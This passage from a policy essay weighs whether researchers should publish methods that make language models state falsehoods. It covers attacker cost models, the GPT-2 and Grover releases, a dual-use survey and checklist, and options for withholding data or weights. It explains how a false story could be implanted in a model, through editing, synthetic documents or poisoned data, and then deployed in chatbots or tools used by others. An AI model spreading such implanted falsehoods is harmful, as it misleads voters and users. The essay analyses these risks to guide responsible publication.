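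**Live chatbots.** Nobody reviews a live chatbot's answers, so the operator saves the 50 cents, but the bad answers reach users. *Tailored Truths* (2025) puts the cost of a debate with its most expensive chatbot at about $0.0045. It estimates that this is 147 times cheaper than paying a Russian troll farm, if a debate is worth three comments. At such prices, the main cost of a bad answer is what it does to the operation, for example by exposing it or correcting the falsehood. The formula becomes

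*cost per usable conversation = (generation + bad share × damage per bad conversation) ÷ usable share*

Suppose a conversation costs $0.01 to generate and the usable shares are again 80% and 85%. If bad conversations do no damage, the implanted model pays for itself after 2.7 million usable conversations. If each bad conversation does $1 of damage, that falls to about 27,000. If users who argue back also reduce the ordinary model's usable share to 60%, it falls to about 4,000. A gap between 60% and 85% is plausible, because prompted models often stopped asserting a falsehood under pressure in experiments by Slocum and colleagues. Targeted induction is therefore most likely to pay for itself in a busy chatbot whose users argue with it and whose operator has a lot to lose from a wrong answer.

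**Attackers who want confusion.** Some operators don't need people to believe anything in particular. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues suggest that occasional incoherent posts may be fine if the aim is to cause chaos, and Musser thinks full automation could already work for campaigns of distraction. Almost any output might then be usable without review, so the error-prone model would no longer cost eight times as much as the ordinary one. It still wouldn't be cheaper, because both models would cost about a cent an item and the operator would also have to pay to alter the error-prone one.

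With ordinary models, a false article can already cost far more to check than to write. *VEX-Bench* (2026) measured both costs, using an automated fact-checker. With two of the cheapest models, an article cost about 0.1 cents to write and over 20 cents to check. An attacker who wants to exhaust fact-checkers has that advantage without altering the model. General induction would add to it only if its errors were harder to check than those an ordinary model writes on request, and nothing in these figures suggests they would be.

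### Would propagandists gain from purpose-built models?

Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues called it a "critical unknown" whether propagandists would do better with models built for influence operations than with generic ones. The answer depends on how much propagandists would have to build and for what purpose.

Training a large model from scratch rarely makes economic sense. Musser compared a $4.6 million training run that produced a perfectly reliable model with an open model that someone had fine-tuned for $600 to produce 85% usable output. The $4.6 million model became cheaper overall only after about 410 million posts, with an interval from 82 million to 1.1 billion. He cites an estimate that the Chinese government posts about 448 million social media comments a year, but many separate officials seem to write them, so no single office would recover the cost. The operator would also risk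 someone releasing a better model before the investment paid off. Open models have improved so much since 2023 that this would probably have happened to an operator who trained a model then.

Fine-tuning is a better investment. In another of Musser's scenarios, the model fine-tuned for $600 became cheaper than a commercial one after about 130,000 posts, if the company had a 0.1% chance of detecting misuse with each draft. The two models were equally good at writing propaganda, so the whole saving came from avoiding the company's monitoring. An unmodified open model of the same quality would have saved slightly more, since the operator wouldn't have had to spend the $600.

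Propagandists could also train a model to be more persuasive. Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues suggest using data on what people click, and warn that advertising firms may develop the know-how for their own purposes. Hackenburg and colleagues' experiments with a small Llama model suggest that this can work, but propagandists may have little use for it if most operations rely on large numbers of short posts, which ordinary models already write well.

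The most serious possibility that Goldstein, Sastry and colleagues describe is a model for other people to use. Somebody could alter its training data so that a particular group always appears alongside false negative stories. A company might then build a summarising tool or a customer-service chatbot on the model, and the tool could produce slanted text without its users knowing why. This is close to targeted induction, and cost per article is the wrong measure, because the attacker is paying for access to someone else's audience:

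*cost per person reached = (cost of altering the model + cost of getting others to adopt it) ÷ people who use it*

If altering the model costs $2,000 and persuading a company to adopt it costs nothing, reaching 100,000 people costs two cents per person, far less than the $5 for placing one article in the earlier example. If only 50 people use it, the cost is $40 per person.

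## The case for and against publishing, and earlier decisions

A cost model can estimate what an attacker gains from a published method, but a researcher deciding whether to publish also has to consider what defenders would gain. *The Offense-Defense Balance of Scientific Knowledge* (Shevlane and Dafoe, 2020) provides a framework for comparing the two, based on whether attackers would find the method anyway, whether they could use it, whether defenders could act on it, and how easily a fix would spread. The framework leaves out science's benefits other than security, so a paper that makes security slightly worse might still be worth publishing.

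Shevlane and Dafoe wrote their paper partly because AI researchers were borrowing arguments from computer security, where publishing a flaw usually helps defenders. A software company can often write a patch within weeks and send it to everyone automatically. Other fields have no such remedy. In 2003 a researcher published a way to work out a building's master key from an ordinary key, and the only complete solution was to replace the lock system. AI often imitates people, so defending against it can mean changing a useful habit, such as trusting a colleague's voice on the phone. They tentatively concluded that publishing AI research makes security worse in a significant fraction of cases. That conclusion covers the whole field, and for methods that make models confidently wrong, the answer depends on the type of method.

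### Would attackers find the method anyway?

Attackers hardly need a paper to make a model less accurate, since Zhang and colleagues got very inaccurate models without induction. Withholding general induction methods would therefore keep little from attackers.

Targeted induction takes more work to discover, but anyone who follows research on model editing already has the basic tool. Many engineers would also think of training a model on documents that repeat a claim. They would need experiments to learn that the model then keeps asserting the claim when someone argues against it, and that editing is poor at implanting a whole story.

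A state agency could run those experiments, but Shevlane and Dafoe warn against considering only the most capable attackers. They expect publication to matter most to people in a "Goldilocks zone", who can apply a method but couldn't have discovered it. For targeted induction, this group might include a political consultancy with one or two machine-learning engineers.

Researchers sometimes argue that another group will soon publish the same result, or that their paper adds little to what is already public. Shevlane and Dafoe say researchers should set both arguments aside and ask what decision they want the whole field to make. This is a sensible rule for unpublished ideas, since otherwise every group could justify publishing by pointing to the others. But papers on induced contrast and model editing are already public, so an estimate of the harm from one more paper still has to take them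 into account.

### Could attackers use it?

*NLP Security and Ethics, in the Wild* (2025), a survey of papers on the security of language technology, notes that malicious actors use published information in attacks, and that criminal hackers misuse software written by security professionals. General induction is technically easy to misuse, because reversing Zhang and colleagues' repair method produces fabrications, but propagandists have little use for random mistakes.

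Targeted induction can produce the falsehood an attacker wants, but the attacker still has to train a model and get people to use it. How much a publication helps the attacker depends on what it includes. The first two columns of this table follow Shevlane and Dafoe's analysis, and the third applies it to targeted induction.

| What researchers publish | Attackers who gain most | What they would get |
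|---|---|---|
| The idea and results | Skilled teams that had nearly discovered it | Knowledge of which approach works |
| Code | Less skilled attackers | A tool that may work for any claim |
| Model weights | Attackers who can't afford the training | A model that asserts the researchers' chosen falsehood |

Model weights require the least skill to use, but how dangerous they are depends on which falsehood was implanted. A model that gives 450°F as the right temperature for baking cakes is useless to a propagandist, but one that repeats a false story about a current election could be used in a chatbot right away. A convenient tool for implanting any claim could be riskier than either model, because the attacker chooses the claim.

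### Could defenders act on it?

General induction mainly helps developers correct honest mistakes. The resulting gains in accuracy are a good reason to publish, but they don't count in Shevlane and Dafoe's calculation because they don't protect anyone from propaganda. Publication also does little to protect against a sabotaged model, since ordinary accuracy tests would probably reveal the damage anyway.

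Defenders learn more from targeted induction. Youssef and colleagues were able to develop a way to reverse ROME edits because ROME was public, and researchers who test lie detectors need models whose beliefs they know. The defences are still incomplete, especially against falsehoods about recent events.

Some defenders would know about these methods even if nobody published them. Anthropic itself described synthetic document fine-tuning, and other large AI companies could probably have worked it out. The defensive benefit of publishing therefore goes mostly to academics, independent auditors and smaller companies.

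### How fast would a fix spread?

A site that hosts models can remove an altered one, as Hugging Face did with PoisonGPT, but it can't delete copies people have already downloaded. Every business that built a product on a copy has to learn of the problem and replace the model. If the falsehood came from poisoned training data, the developer can filter the next dataset, but the current model may retain the falsehood.

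A generally inaccurate model is easier to deal with, because its users can test it and switch to a better one. Neither a patch nor a better model helps people who have already read false text on social media. Telling everyone to be more sceptical is a poor substitute for a patch, because it puts the burden on readers and, as Shevlane and Dafoe point out, may lead them to distrust true information too.

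On these four factors, publishing general induction methods neither helps nor harms security much, so the decision can rest on the scientific benefits. For targeted induction, the benefits and risks of publishing are closer to equal, and the decision depends heavily on whether researchers release only a description or something an attacker can run.

### "Obscurity is not security"

Vykopal and colleagues published their results, their code and the false articles the models had written. They cited a motto from security engineering, "security through obscurity is NOT security", and argued that the public has a right to know what these models can do. They also argued that the barriers were already very low. Attackers could find out what a model would write by asking it, and generating all 1,200 articles with ChatGPT would have cost about $10.

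The motto is weaker evidence than the $10 figure. It means that engineers shouldn't rely on keeping a system's design secret, but it doesn't follow that giving attackers more information never helps them. The motto can also make openness look right whatever the facts are. Shevlane and Dafoe describe how Richard Socher, then chief scientist at Salesforce, criticised OpenAI for withholding GPT-2, arguing that such models were not dangerous. When his own team published a model, he said that such models were dangerous and that this was a reason for openness.

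The argument from low barriers is much stronger. A propagandist could generate similar articles for less than a cent each, so keeping the collection secret would have added almost nothing to their costs. Low barriers also reduce the benefit of publishing the articles, because defenders could generate their own just as cheaply. The expensive part of the study was having people read most of the articles. The resulting comparison of which models refused is probably more useful to developers than to propagandists.

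*The Pitfalls of "Security by Obscurity"* (2025) reports that security researchers have overwhelmingly supported work on tools with both good and bad uses, because the same functions can protect dissidents and journalists, and because people have to study a harm to reduce it. It also says the judgement depends on context. A model that treats a false election story as true doesn't protect dissidents or journalists, so the case for publishing it rests on what researchers can learn from it.

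The argument that attackers already face low barriers fails when a paper removes those barriers. Suppose a team spends $20,000 implanting a false story about a real referendum in a model and then releases the model. An attacker who wants to spread that story saves $20,000 and no longer needs an engineer. Only attackers who already had the money and the skill could have built such a model themselves. The team could instead demonstrate the method with a harmless falsehood, which would give other researchers most of what they need to judge the method.

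### Release can't be undone

Researchers can publish a withheld method later but can't take back a published one, which is a reason to wait when the consequences are hard to predict, as they often are in this area. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) warns that AI research meant for defence can also speed up attacks, sometimes shifting the balance between the two in unpredictable ways.

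But waiting also keeps the method from defenders. It is worthwhile only if somebody uses the time to learn something or prepare a defence, and if nobody else publishes the method first. An altered model soon becomes less useful as newer models overtake it, although a written method or a general tool may work on the newer models too. The fact that a release cannot be undone is therefore a stronger reason to withhold a tool than to withhold a single altered model, unless the model's falsehood is useful right away.

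Restrictions can also be hard to reverse. Jack Clark, OpenAI's policy director at the time of GPT-2, said that "policy is a ratchet" (quoted in Willison, 2024). He was talking about powers given to governments, though, and a research team can end its own delay much more easily.

### Small contributions add up

A paper that barely helps attackers may look harmless, but attackers can use every paper. If ten papers each cut the cost of an attack by 5%, the remaining cost is

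0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60

of what it was, a reduction of about 40%, although none of the ten teams had much reason to hold back. Shevlane and Dafoe therefore recommend assessing the family of methods that a paper belongs to, including what is likely to come next. In 2019 some people argued that GPT-2 was useless for disinformation because its text was hard to direct. Later that year, other researchers released models that could write an article to match a given title.

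Across the whole family of methods, the two types of induction are heading in different directions. Work on general induction is moving towards more varied errors, which are even less useful to a propagandist. Work on targeted induction has progressed from single facts to detailed stories that a model defends when challenged, which is much closer to what a propagandist might want. Defences are accumulating too, including tools for reversing edits and comparing models, but the objection to targeted induction is still a strong one.

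### Methods that may matter later

An induction method that seems harmless today could become much more useful for disinformation if ordinary models start refusing more requests to write falsehoods, as the earlier cost example suggested for an implanted model. A team that publishes now can't know what models will refuse in 2030.

The reply is that open models that comply today will still be available then, which limits how far an attacker's baseline can fall. If readers and platforms come to expect better text, those models might no longer be good enough, and an attacker would probably want a newer model with its refusals removed. General induction doesn't remove refusals, and targeted induction deals with only one falsehood at a time. The objection is strongest for deceptive chatbots and corrupted models.

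### GPT-2 and the nine-month delay

In February 2019 OpenAI announced GPT-2, a language model that could write coherent paragraphs, but withheld the full version. OpenAI's *Better language models and their implications* (2019) explains that the company feared people would use the model for misleading news, impersonation, abuse and spam. OpenAI knew that other researchers could reproduce the model, and said it wasn't sure the decision was right. It released a much smaller version at once and larger ones over the next nine months.

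| Month in 2019 | Parameters in the version released | Situation at the time |
|---|---|---|
| February | 124 million | OpenAI announced its concerns about misuse |
| May | 355 million | Talk of misuse on the forums it monitored had declined |
| August | 774 million | OpenAI had spoken with more than five groups that had replicated GPT-2 |
| November | 1.5 billion (full model) | OpenAI had seen no strong evidence of misuse |

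*Release Strategies and the Social Impacts of Language Models* (Solaiman, Brundage and colleagues, 2019) reports that OpenAI looked for misuse of GPT-2 by monitoring websites and anonymous forums with a history of spreading disinformation or organising hate movements. Some users discussed misusing the model, but they showed little technical understanding, and OpenAI found no sign that they were writing code. OpenAI attributed their interest to press coverage of the announcement, so the public warning that the model was dangerous may have drawn their attention to it.

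OpenAI had not seen GPT-2 misused, but its monitoring could not show what well-funded groups were doing in private. It knew that several governments had experimented with GPT-2 and similar models. Its partners at the Middlebury Institute of International Studies also showed that fine-tuned versions of GPT-2 could write consistent propaganda for four extremist ideologies.

The delay produced information that helped with the final decision. In a survey by partners at Cornell University, people rated the credibility of text from the three larger versions at 6.07, 6.72 and 6.91 out of 10. The largest version scored only slightly higher than the one before it, which made OpenAI more willing to release it. By then two master's students at Brown University had published their own version, partly to show how easy it was. A student in Munich had planned to do the same but changed his mind after talking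 to other researchers.

MIT Technology Review reported that some researchers thought the replications had made the delay pointless, while Peter Eckersley of the Partnership on AI, an industry and research group, called it "a useful experiment". The Gradient's *OpenAI Shouldn’t Release Their Full Language Model* had supported the original decision because fake text had never been so easy to produce.

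The feared harms had not appeared by the time OpenAI released the full model, according to The Decoder's *From GPT-2 to Claude Mythos*. OpenAI may have overestimated the danger, or the delay may have prevented some misuse. Nobody can tell which without knowing what would have happened if OpenAI had released it in February. The broader worry was partly right but early. Influence operations now use much better models to write articles and posts, though many still struggle to find an audience.

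Staged release did not catch on, and companies began releasing models with built-in safeguards instead. In 2026, however, Anthropic limited Claude Mythos Preview to selected partners. The model had found thousands of serious software flaws, which the partners could fix during the delay. In 2019 there was no comparable fix for the public's willingness to believe a well-written article. A delay before publishing a method for targeted induction would likewise be most useful if sites that host models used the time to build and test a detector.

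### Grover, a fake-news generator meant for detection

Researchers at the University of Washington and the Allen Institute for Artificial Intelligence responded to the same danger by building a fake-news generator called Grover (Zellers, Holtzman and colleagues, 2019, *Defending Against Neural Fake News*). It writes an article to match details such as a headline, a date and the website it should imitate. People found propaganda more trustworthy after Grover rewrote it, rating the rewritten versions 2.42 out of 3, compared with 2.19 for the originals.

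Grover was also the best detector of its own articles. A version adapted for detection distinguished them from human-written news with 92% accuracy, compared with 73% for the next best detector. The researchers concluded that defenders would have little recourse if generators stayed private.

Zellers gave further reasons in The Gradient's *Why We Released Grover*. Propaganda has to be "tightly on-message", and Grover still needed a lot of human direction. A serious attacker could also build something stronger, since the largest version cost only about $35,000. The team published the smaller versions and shared the largest with more than 30 research groups that applied for it. Several months later, the team made that version public too.

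The 92% figure depends on having about 5,000 articles from the generator the defender wants to detect. With between 16 and 256 examples, accuracy was around 50%, no better than guessing. Adding articles from a smaller version of Grover raised accuracy to about 78%. This is good evidence that access to a similar generator helps defenders, but it doesn't show that the team had to release the largest model, because the added articles came from a smaller one.

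OpenAI's own detector further weakens the case for releasing weights. Solaiman and colleagues built it from RoBERTa, a model with a different design that isn't meant for generating text, and trained it on samples of GPT-2's output. It identified GPT-2's writing with about 95% accuracy. OpenAI had published a large set of samples in May, six months before it released the full model, so outside researchers could study detection without the weights. But with samples alone, they could not test how well detection works after an attacker fine-tunes the model.

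Even 95% accuracy is too low for a detector to be used alone. A detector that wrongly flagged 5% of human writing would mislabel 50,000 of every million human posts as machine-written. OpenAI thought a deployed system would probably need 99.9% to 99.99% accuracy.

Both detectors performed poorly on text from newer models. In 2023 Vykopal and colleagues tested them on articles from ten such models, using a measure on which 0.5 is chance and 1 is perfect. Grover scored 0.59 and OpenAI's detector 0.68, while newer detectors trained on the output of more recent models reached 0.97. Grover had lost most of its value as a detector within four years, but training detectors on a generator's output still worked. The test included no deliberate attempts to evade detection, so even the best scores may be too optimistic.

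These results don't show that releasing Grover was a mistake. Investigators have not linked it to any of the operations described earlier, though an operator could have run it privately without leaving a trace. Its release may have helped later researchers build better detectors. But detecting machine-written text has become less useful against disinformation, because honest people now use language models too, and some of the operations published accurate text under false names.

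Samples of text would not be enough to study targeted induction, because some of the most promising ways to find an implanted falsehood involve examining the model itself. Researchers could share an altered model with selected teams, as Zellers and his colleagues first did with the largest Grover. Zellers called that arrangement "far from ideal". Checking every applicant took a lot of time, and his team had written the rules alone, so another group with a more powerful generator could have chosen completely different ones.

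## What researchers, conferences and laboratories do in practice

The team behind Grover had to write its own rules for sharing a model that could do harm, and many researchers have to do much the same. In *Thorny Roses*, Kaffee, Arora and colleagues (2023) surveyed people who work in natural language processing (NLP), the study of how computers handle human language. Only 37.5% felt positive about their institutions' support for preventing misuse of their work.

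### Who answered and what they did

The survey was about dual use, which roughly means using research for a harmful purpose its makers didn't intend. It ran from April to June 2022, months before ChatGPT appeared. Kaffee and colleagues advertised it on Twitter, Reddit and professional mailing lists. Of the 256 people who started it, only 48 finished. Most of the others stopped after the opening questions about themselves, so the researchers discarded their answers. Thirty of the 48 worked in academia, and PhD students were the largest group. Three lived in Asia, one in Africa, and most of the rest in Europe and North America.

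With so few answers, the percentages are only a rough guide. People who care about misuse were also more likely to finish a 23-question form about it, so the field may be less concerned than these respondents. Not all of them were sympathetic, though, and one wrote, "Please don't ruin science."

Of 48 respondents, 77% said dual use was at least somewhat important to their research, but only 46% thought about it often or always. When asked what they did to prevent misuse, 31.8% said they did nothing. Another 22.7% said they chose tasks that seemed hard to misuse, but didn't explain how they could tell. (These two percentages are apparently out of a different total, since neither gives a whole number of people out of 48.) Others wrote ethics statements, described the limits of their work or restricted access to it.

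Respondents mostly considered misuse when choosing an idea or writing the paper, and less often after submitting it. Misuse may therefore get less attention when a trained model is released, because a team may upload it only after a conference has accepted the paper. Kaffee and colleagues also say that harms are often easier to identify once a model or dataset is finished.

The respondents often named deliberate manipulation, including disinformation, as a possible harm. They also rated how vulnerable their own tasks were to misuse, from 1 to 5. Text generation and dialogue systems averaged 3.8. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, averaged 3.0, although the editing method ROME came from that field. Some of these averages may rest on as few as three answers, so the gap is weak evidence of a real difference.

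### What counts as dual use

Kaffee and colleagues first showed respondents a broad definition of dual use, which covered any task that someone could intentionally use for a harmful purpose besides its main one. Although 56% agreed with it, many found it vague and asked what "task" and "harmful" meant. The researchers then narrowed dual use to the malicious reuse of technical and research artefacts, such as code, data and models, that were developed without harmful intent. They defined malicious reuse as reuse that harms any group in society, particularly marginalised ones.

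The definition leaves out unintended harm, such as gender bias in machine translation. It also leaves out work whose main purpose is harmful. The researchers' example is predicting which offenders will reoffend.

A propagandist who reverses induce-then-contrast decoding to fabricate text clearly fits this definition. A developer who fine-tunes a model on true biographies and accidentally makes it less accurate does not, because the developer has no malicious intent. The model-editing study by Chen and colleagues is harder to place. They set out to show that an attack works in order to warn people, so someone who uses their results to spread a lie is misusing research that had a good purpose. But a critic could say that the main use of an attack demonstration is harmful, so it falls outside the definition.

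State propaganda also fits the definition awkwardly. Kaffee and colleagues distinguish harm from "sanction", meaning penalties that those in power regard as justified. A propaganda agency normally has its own government's approval, and the definition leaves unclear whether that matters.

### Eight questions

The survey also led to a checklist, which the researchers wanted conferences to add to their existing ones. Its eight questions, slightly shortened, are:

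- **C1.** Did you explain the intended use of the artefacts you created?
- **C2.** Can companies or governments use them for surveillance?
- **C3.** Can anyone use them for military purposes?
- **C4.** Can anyone use them to harm or oppress people, particularly marginalised groups?
- **C5.** Can anyone use them to manipulate people, for example by spreading disinformation?
- **C6.** Did you use your institution's resources, or others, to limit misuse?
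- **C7.** Has your institution given you ethics training that covered misuse?
- **C8.** Did your institution's ethics board review the artefacts for dual use and approve them?

Question C5 on the checklist comes closest to covering methods that make models state falsehoods, but it applies equally to any program that writes fluent text, so an honest author would also have to answer yes for a translation system or a summariser. Authors answering it don't have to say how much easier their work would make disinformation, or compared with what, and nothing in the checklist requires them to say what they plan to release.

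Kaffee and colleagues kept their checklist short, citing evidence from medicine that simple checklists reduce errors best. They acknowledge the criticism that checklists can shift responsibility away from the people who build a system, and call theirs a starting point.

Ungless, Vitsakis and colleagues (2024) give more detailed guidance in *ETHICS WHITEPAPER*, arranged by project stage. They say a team should first ask how people could abuse the system and whether to take on the task at all. The team should then check its work during development instead of waiting until the end, and its organisation should set up an ethics board if it doesn't have one. Ungless and colleagues also warn that adopting a code of ethics isn't enough, because people still have to think about how it applies.

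Asking early is especially useful for targeted induction, because the team has to choose a falsehood before it trains anything. Replacing a political story with a harmless one takes no extra effort at that stage, but after training it means redoing much of the work.

### Conferences and ethics boards

Conferences can require authors to consider misuse even if their employers don't. By 2023 the conferences of the Association for Computational Linguistics (ACL) required statements on ethical impact. But Kaffee and colleagues wrote that existing checklists did not yet cover dual use, including those of ACL Rolling Review (the association's shared reviewing system) and NeurIPS (a large machine-learning conference).

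A year later, Ungless and colleagues wrote that NeurIPS evaluates papers for ethical concerns at submission, and that the ACL checklist covers ethical implications, limitations and the treatment of human annotators. Neither account mentions a rule specifically about methods for inducing falsehoods. Conferences revise their rules, so an author submitting in 2026 could face requirements added since then.

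Even a strict rule may come too late to keep a method private. Zhang and colleagues put their paper online in December 2023, about 16 months before a conference published it in the spring of 2025. Reviewers could have kept it out of the proceedings, but anyone could already have read it. The reviewers could still have influenced anything the team had not yet released, such as a trained model.

A university ethics board can step in earlier. According to Kaffee and colleagues, though, boards typically review machine-learning projects that involve human participants or annotators, and rarely consider wider effects on society. Zhang and colleagues cover both subjects in their ethics section, first reporting that they paid the people who checked the model's answers about nine dollars an hour, then discussing the risk of misuse. A team that trains a model on invented documents without involving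 any participants might never have to approach a board.

A 2021 proposal by Bernstein and colleagues would close that gap by having a separate board review research proposals for harm to society, including dual use. They tested the idea, and Kaffee and colleagues report that the board's focus on ethics influenced the proposals. Such a board could ask a team to pick a different falsehood before the team spends money on training.

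Outright bans have less support. Kaffee and colleagues cite Marchant and Pope, who argued in 2009 that bans on research are hard to enforce internationally, soon become outdated and depend on predictions that nobody can make reliably. Marchant and Pope preferred to prohibit misuse and leave limits on publication to scientists.

### What six research teams released

The table compares six works on induction. The sample is small and hand-picked, so it can illustrate what researchers do but can't show how common each practice is. "Not established" means the answer is uncertain, not "no".

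| Work | Code | False training data | Altered weights | Misuse discussed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Induce-then-contrast decoding, Zhang and colleagues | Address given | Described as available | "Model" described as available; unclear whether this includes the altered copy | Yes, in one paragraph |
| HICD, Jiang and colleagues | Address given | Largely built from public tests | None to release, since the method alters the model as it runs | No |
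| *DHI* | No address | No address | No address | No |
| Persona vectors, Anthropic | Not established | Not established | Not established | Not established |
| Synthetic document fine-tuning | Available for a follow-up study | Not established | Not established | Developers urged caution outside research |
| Model editing, Chen and colleagues | Project website given; release not established | Dataset built; release not established | Not established | Yes, as the main subject |

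Zhang and colleagues warned about misuse and said they hoped their work would help people understand and reduce the problem, but they did not describe any step they had taken to limit misuse. Jiang and colleagues listed only technical limitations, such as the amount of computing their method needs and its dependence on choosing the right attention heads for each task.

A missing paragraph on misuse is at most a minor fault in a paper on general induction, since such methods offer propagandists little. Missing code can do more damage. *DHI* lists a lower score for the 2023 method than its inventors published, and outsiders can't easily find out why without the code. It also gives two conflicting values for the setting that controls how strongly training pushes the weak copy away from correct answers, and the code would probably show which one produced the results.

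Chen and colleagues defended publication by saying it would raise public awareness. They argued that editing methods are easy to use and already widespread, so attackers may have exploited them. They cited no case of this. If they are right, attackers learned little from the paper, and defenders gained a reason to build detectors. The argument would be weaker for a method that was new and difficult to use.

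When the developers of synthetic document fine-tuning described the technique in 2025, critics objected that planting false beliefs would give AI systems a reason to distrust the people who train them. One of the developers accepted that publishing might have been a mistake, but thought hiding important results that depended on the technique would have been worse. The developers recommended caution in using it outside research, and said that anyone who used it there should tell the model. The debate was about trust between AI systems and their developers, and it doesn't settle whether the technique helps propagandists.

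Other researchers have since used the technique. *What Happens When You Train Models on False Facts?* examines whether an implanted claim changes a model's related beliefs, for example whether a model taught that astronomers found a new planet in 2025 also predicts new astronomy textbooks. The paper's code is public, so withholding only the original team's code would now protect very little.

Anthropic tested persona vectors on two models that anyone can download. Other researchers can start from the same models, which they couldn't do with a closed model such as Claude, so the experiments are easier to repeat even if the company releases nothing else.

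### Release options and what they cost

A team can release all of its finished work or hold some of it back. Each way of holding work back protects against different people, and most make it harder for other researchers to check the result.

| Option | What the team withholds | Cost to replication |
|---|---|---|
| Full release | Nothing | None |
| Method without the false training data | The invented examples or documents | Others have to write their own, and may get different results |
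| No altered weights | The trained model | Others have to pay for training and may end up with a different model |
| Access on request | Data or weights, from anyone the team hasn't approved | Delay, paperwork and the exclusion of some legitimate researchers |
| Delay for a fix | The risky parts, or the whole paper, for a set time | Outsiders can't check the withheld work until the delay ends |

**Withholding the training data** can make a result very hard to reproduce. When Zhang and colleagues tried different sets of false examples with the same original model, the improvement in its MC1 score ranged from 1.5 to 8.7 points. Another team that wrote its own examples might get a fifth of the published gain and not know whether the method or the data caused the difference. Withholding the data would hinder an attacker much less, because public collections of false answers already exist and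 an ordinary model can write more.

**Withholding the weights** protects mainly against people who can't train a model themselves. Suppose implanting a falsehood costs $2,000. A propagandist with an engineer could rebuild the model for that amount, while one without an engineer couldn't rebuild it at all. Ten research teams that wanted to test detectors would each have to rebuild it, spending $20,000 in total. Their models might also differ, since Slocum and colleagues found that synthetic document fine-tuning often, but not always, implants genuine beliefs. If a detector then worked for one team and failed for another, the teams couldn't be sure they had tested it on the same kind of belief.

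Researchers can withhold altered weights only if a method produces them. Steering and dispersed attention don't change the model's weights, so anyone who has the code and the original model has everything needed to use these methods.

**Access on request** lets auditors examine the same model without making it public. Restricting access can hurt legitimate users, as Kaffee and colleagues note. Researchers at well-known universities will usually find it easier to prove good intentions than independent researchers will. An approved recipient can still pass the model on.

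If a team delays publication so that hosting sites can build a detector, it should contact them first and agree on an end date. With a general method, there is no obvious fix to wait for, and every month of delay holds back work on making models more accurate.

Kaffee and colleagues also describe a technical safeguard from Henderson and colleagues, who proposed training models to resist later adaptation to harmful tasks. This might deter someone from adding a new falsehood to a released model, but it would not remove one that the researchers had already put there.

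### One submission, reviewed twice

Imagine a team that has found a cheaper way to make a language model state falsehoods. In the general version of its paper, the method produces an error-prone copy, which the team subtracts from the original to improve accuracy. In the targeted version, the method implants a false story that forged postal votes decided a real, recent referendum. The team wants to use the resulting model to test lie detectors, and plans to put its weights online for anyone to download. These are its answers to the checklist:

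| Question | General method | Targeted method with ready-made weights |
|---|---|---|
| C1. Intended use explained? | Yes, correcting errors | Yes, testing lie detectors |
| C2. Surveillance? | No | No |
| C3. Military use? | Unlikely | Possibly, in wartime propaganda |
| C4. Harm to groups? | Possibly, through random false claims | Yes, if the story blames a minority for the forgery |
| C5. Disinformation? | Yes, in principle | Yes, immediately |
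| C6. Resources used to limit misuse? | No | No |
| C7. Ethics training? | Yes | Yes |
| C8. Approved by an ethics board? | No, as the study had no participants | No, for the same reason |

The yes-or-no answers for the two papers are almost the same. A reviewer who counted them would treat the papers alike, and one who rejected any paper with a yes to C5 would reject both. The explanations beside C5 are much more useful, and they lead to two questions that the checklist leaves out: how much would the release add to what an attacker can already do, and how much skill would the attacker need?

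For the general paper, the answers are "very little" and "a fair amount". The reviewer should let the team publish the method, code and data with a short statement on misuse, and could reasonably allow the weak copy's weights too. The reviewer could usefully ask the team to report how often the weak copy is wrong by itself and whether its text is coherent, which papers of this kind usually omit. Those figures would let readers judge the risk and would also show how the repair works. The team could answer C6 and C8 more fully next time, but withholding the paper until it did so would not protect anyone.

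The reviewer should treat the targeted paper differently, mostly because of the model's weights. Someone without machine learning training could put the model behind a chatbot and have it tell voters about forged votes. An ordinary model with a hidden instruction could do that too, but users might more easily argue it out of the story. The reviewer should ask the team to keep this model off public download sites and to get an independent review before sharing it with anyone.

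Researchers can still publish the method if they use a harmless falsehood to demonstrate it. They need to choose the falsehood carefully, because the implanted claims that best escaped detection in experiments by Slocum and colleagues were about recent events. Replacing a false claim about a recent referendum with a false baking temperature would make detection easier and the results less informative. An invented result from a minor chess tournament held in the same month as the referendum would be about as recent and almost useless to a propagandist. The researchers could release the full weights of a model trained on the chess claim, and others could test their detectors on the same model.

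The team might object, perhaps correctly, that models handle political claims differently from chess results. It could then give only approved auditors access to the referendum model and publish only the detectors' scores on it. The code would need a separate decision. If the code were a finished tool that implanted any story a user typed in, swapping the referendum for chess would hardly reduce the risk, since a propagandist could type in the referendum story. The reviewer could then ask the team to publish the measurement code and a description of the method, and to share the implanting tool only on request while hosting sites prepared a detector.
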